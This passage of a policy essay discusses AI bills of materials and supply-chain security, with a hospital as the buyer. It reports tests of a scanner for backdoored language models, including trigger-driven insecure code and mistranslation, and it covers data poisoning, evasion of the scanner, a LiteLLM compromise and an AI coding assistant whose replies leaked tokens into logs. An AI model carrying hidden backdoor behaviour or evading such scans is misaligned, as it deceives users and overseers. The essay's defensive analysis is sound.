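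The researchers tested the scanner on 47 models backdoored for the purpose. It caught 36 of the 41 models (about 88 per cent) whose trigger always produced the same output. For the six models whose trigger made them write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were fairly narrow. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all thirteen about a quarter of the time. False alarms matter more to a platform than to the hospital. If Hugging Face scanned the 97,940 models in the study by Erfan and colleagues, a false-alarm rate of just 1 per cent would wrongly accuse the publishers of nearly a thousand models. The scanner was tested on models of up to about 14 billion parameters.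 Triggers that lead to varied outputs were also harder to reconstruct, and a translation model that drops the word "not" is one such case, because it produces a different sentence each time. Attackers who know how the scanner works may find ways to avoid the memorisation it depends on.

The vendor should still run something like this on medical-base 2, because a scan that catches most crude backdoors is much better than no scan. The vendor can't scan the speech service's model because it doesn't have the weights.

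### When the developer will not open its data

Critics of bills of materials could cite both cases as evidence that the records are not worth demanding. Developers also object to listing their training data sources, because their choice of data is one of their main advantages over competitors and a list could invite lawsuits. They might add, with some justification, that a public list would show attackers which websites to poison.

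But the buyer can usually do without the data. A hospital that received all 260 billion tokens would not know what to do with them. Friedman and Leiserson propose a duty to answer questions, under which the developer could search its own records for poisoned pages and answer only "yes" or "no". For a critical system, an outside auditor could check the search under a confidentiality agreement.

Friedman and Leiserson argue that buyers who can see where data came from will reward developers who choose it carefully. A yes-or-no service keeps the sources secret, so it gives developers little reason to improve them before something goes wrong.

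### Records of things that keep changing

A bill of materials describes software at one moment. LiteLLM went from version 1.83 at the end of March to 1.107 in October, a new minor version roughly every nine days, so a bill that a vendor updated yearly would be wrong almost all the time. Labels can be worse than old version numbers. On 21 October the container image label "main-stable" pointed to the malicious build from 11:46 to 14:20 and to something else before and after, so an inventory that recorded only the label would not show which build was installed.

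Software can fix most of this. A build system can write a new bill for every release, with the hash of each file, and keep the old ones. This takes little work once it is set up. The objection is stronger for outside services, because the hospital never receives a file to hash. The hospital could instead ask the speech provider for a dated list of its model changes, which the provider needs anyway to know what it is running.

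Agents make the problem harder because they can pick up tools that aren't on any list made beforehand. FutureSearch's engineer ran into a simple version of this when the compromised library came in with a plugin.

The best approach is to record some things in advance and others as the agent runs. Friedman and Leiserson want the SBOM that accompanies an AIBOM to include the software that runs an agent and connects it to tools. That software is fairly stable, and an organisation can also decide in advance which tools an agent may use. A log can then record which of them it used, but such a log is sensitive. LiteLLM first said that the intruder in the October attack had taken engineers' tokens from the company's own logs, where an AI coding assistant's replies sometimes included them. The company later corrected parts of that account, but the danger is real, and anyone who logs everything an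 agent does should strip out the secrets first.

### Who pays, and who reads

Small developers have good reason to dislike these requirements. A company like LiteLLM, or a volunteer with an afternoon a week, can't employ people to fill in fifty fields, and security work takes time from everything else they do. In the week of the October attack, LiteLLM had temporarily given more people the right to publish releases so that two engineers could send customers fixes every day. It isn't clear how much this helped the attacker, but it is the kind of exception a small team makes when customers are waiting.

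The short common list that Friedman and Leiserson propose would help here, because someone could then write one tool for everybody. This has largely happened with ordinary software. More than 24 commercial and open-source products signed up for CISA's 2024 showcase of SBOM tools. Friedman and Leiserson also recall the early SBOM motto, "crawl, then walk, then run", which is a reasonable way to treat a small firm. Volunteers can already use PyPI's publishing service and attestations.

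The work of documenting a component should also fall on those who make money from it. If the hospital's vendor sells a product built on a volunteer's library, the vendor can generate the entry for that library. But it can't reconstruct how somebody else trained a model, so small developers who publish weights should at least write down their data sources while they still know them.

The last objection is the most damaging: even when records are complete and accurate, nobody may read them. The October build record contained the lookalike repository's name from the start, but the people who noticed it were researchers who already knew that something was wrong. The company had known since May that its master key had been public. *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) introduces a November podcast in which Friedman discusses what organisations should do with SBOM data once they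 have it, so even a leading advocate of the records treats this question as unresolved.

People will not read thousands of bills of materials, so a program should compare each new one with the flaw databases, refuse any release from the wrong repository, and alert a named person only when something fails. Larger vendors can run such a program themselves. The hospital, with forty suppliers and perhaps two people in charge of security, would do better to pay someone to run it and to require each vendor by contract to report a compromised component within hours.
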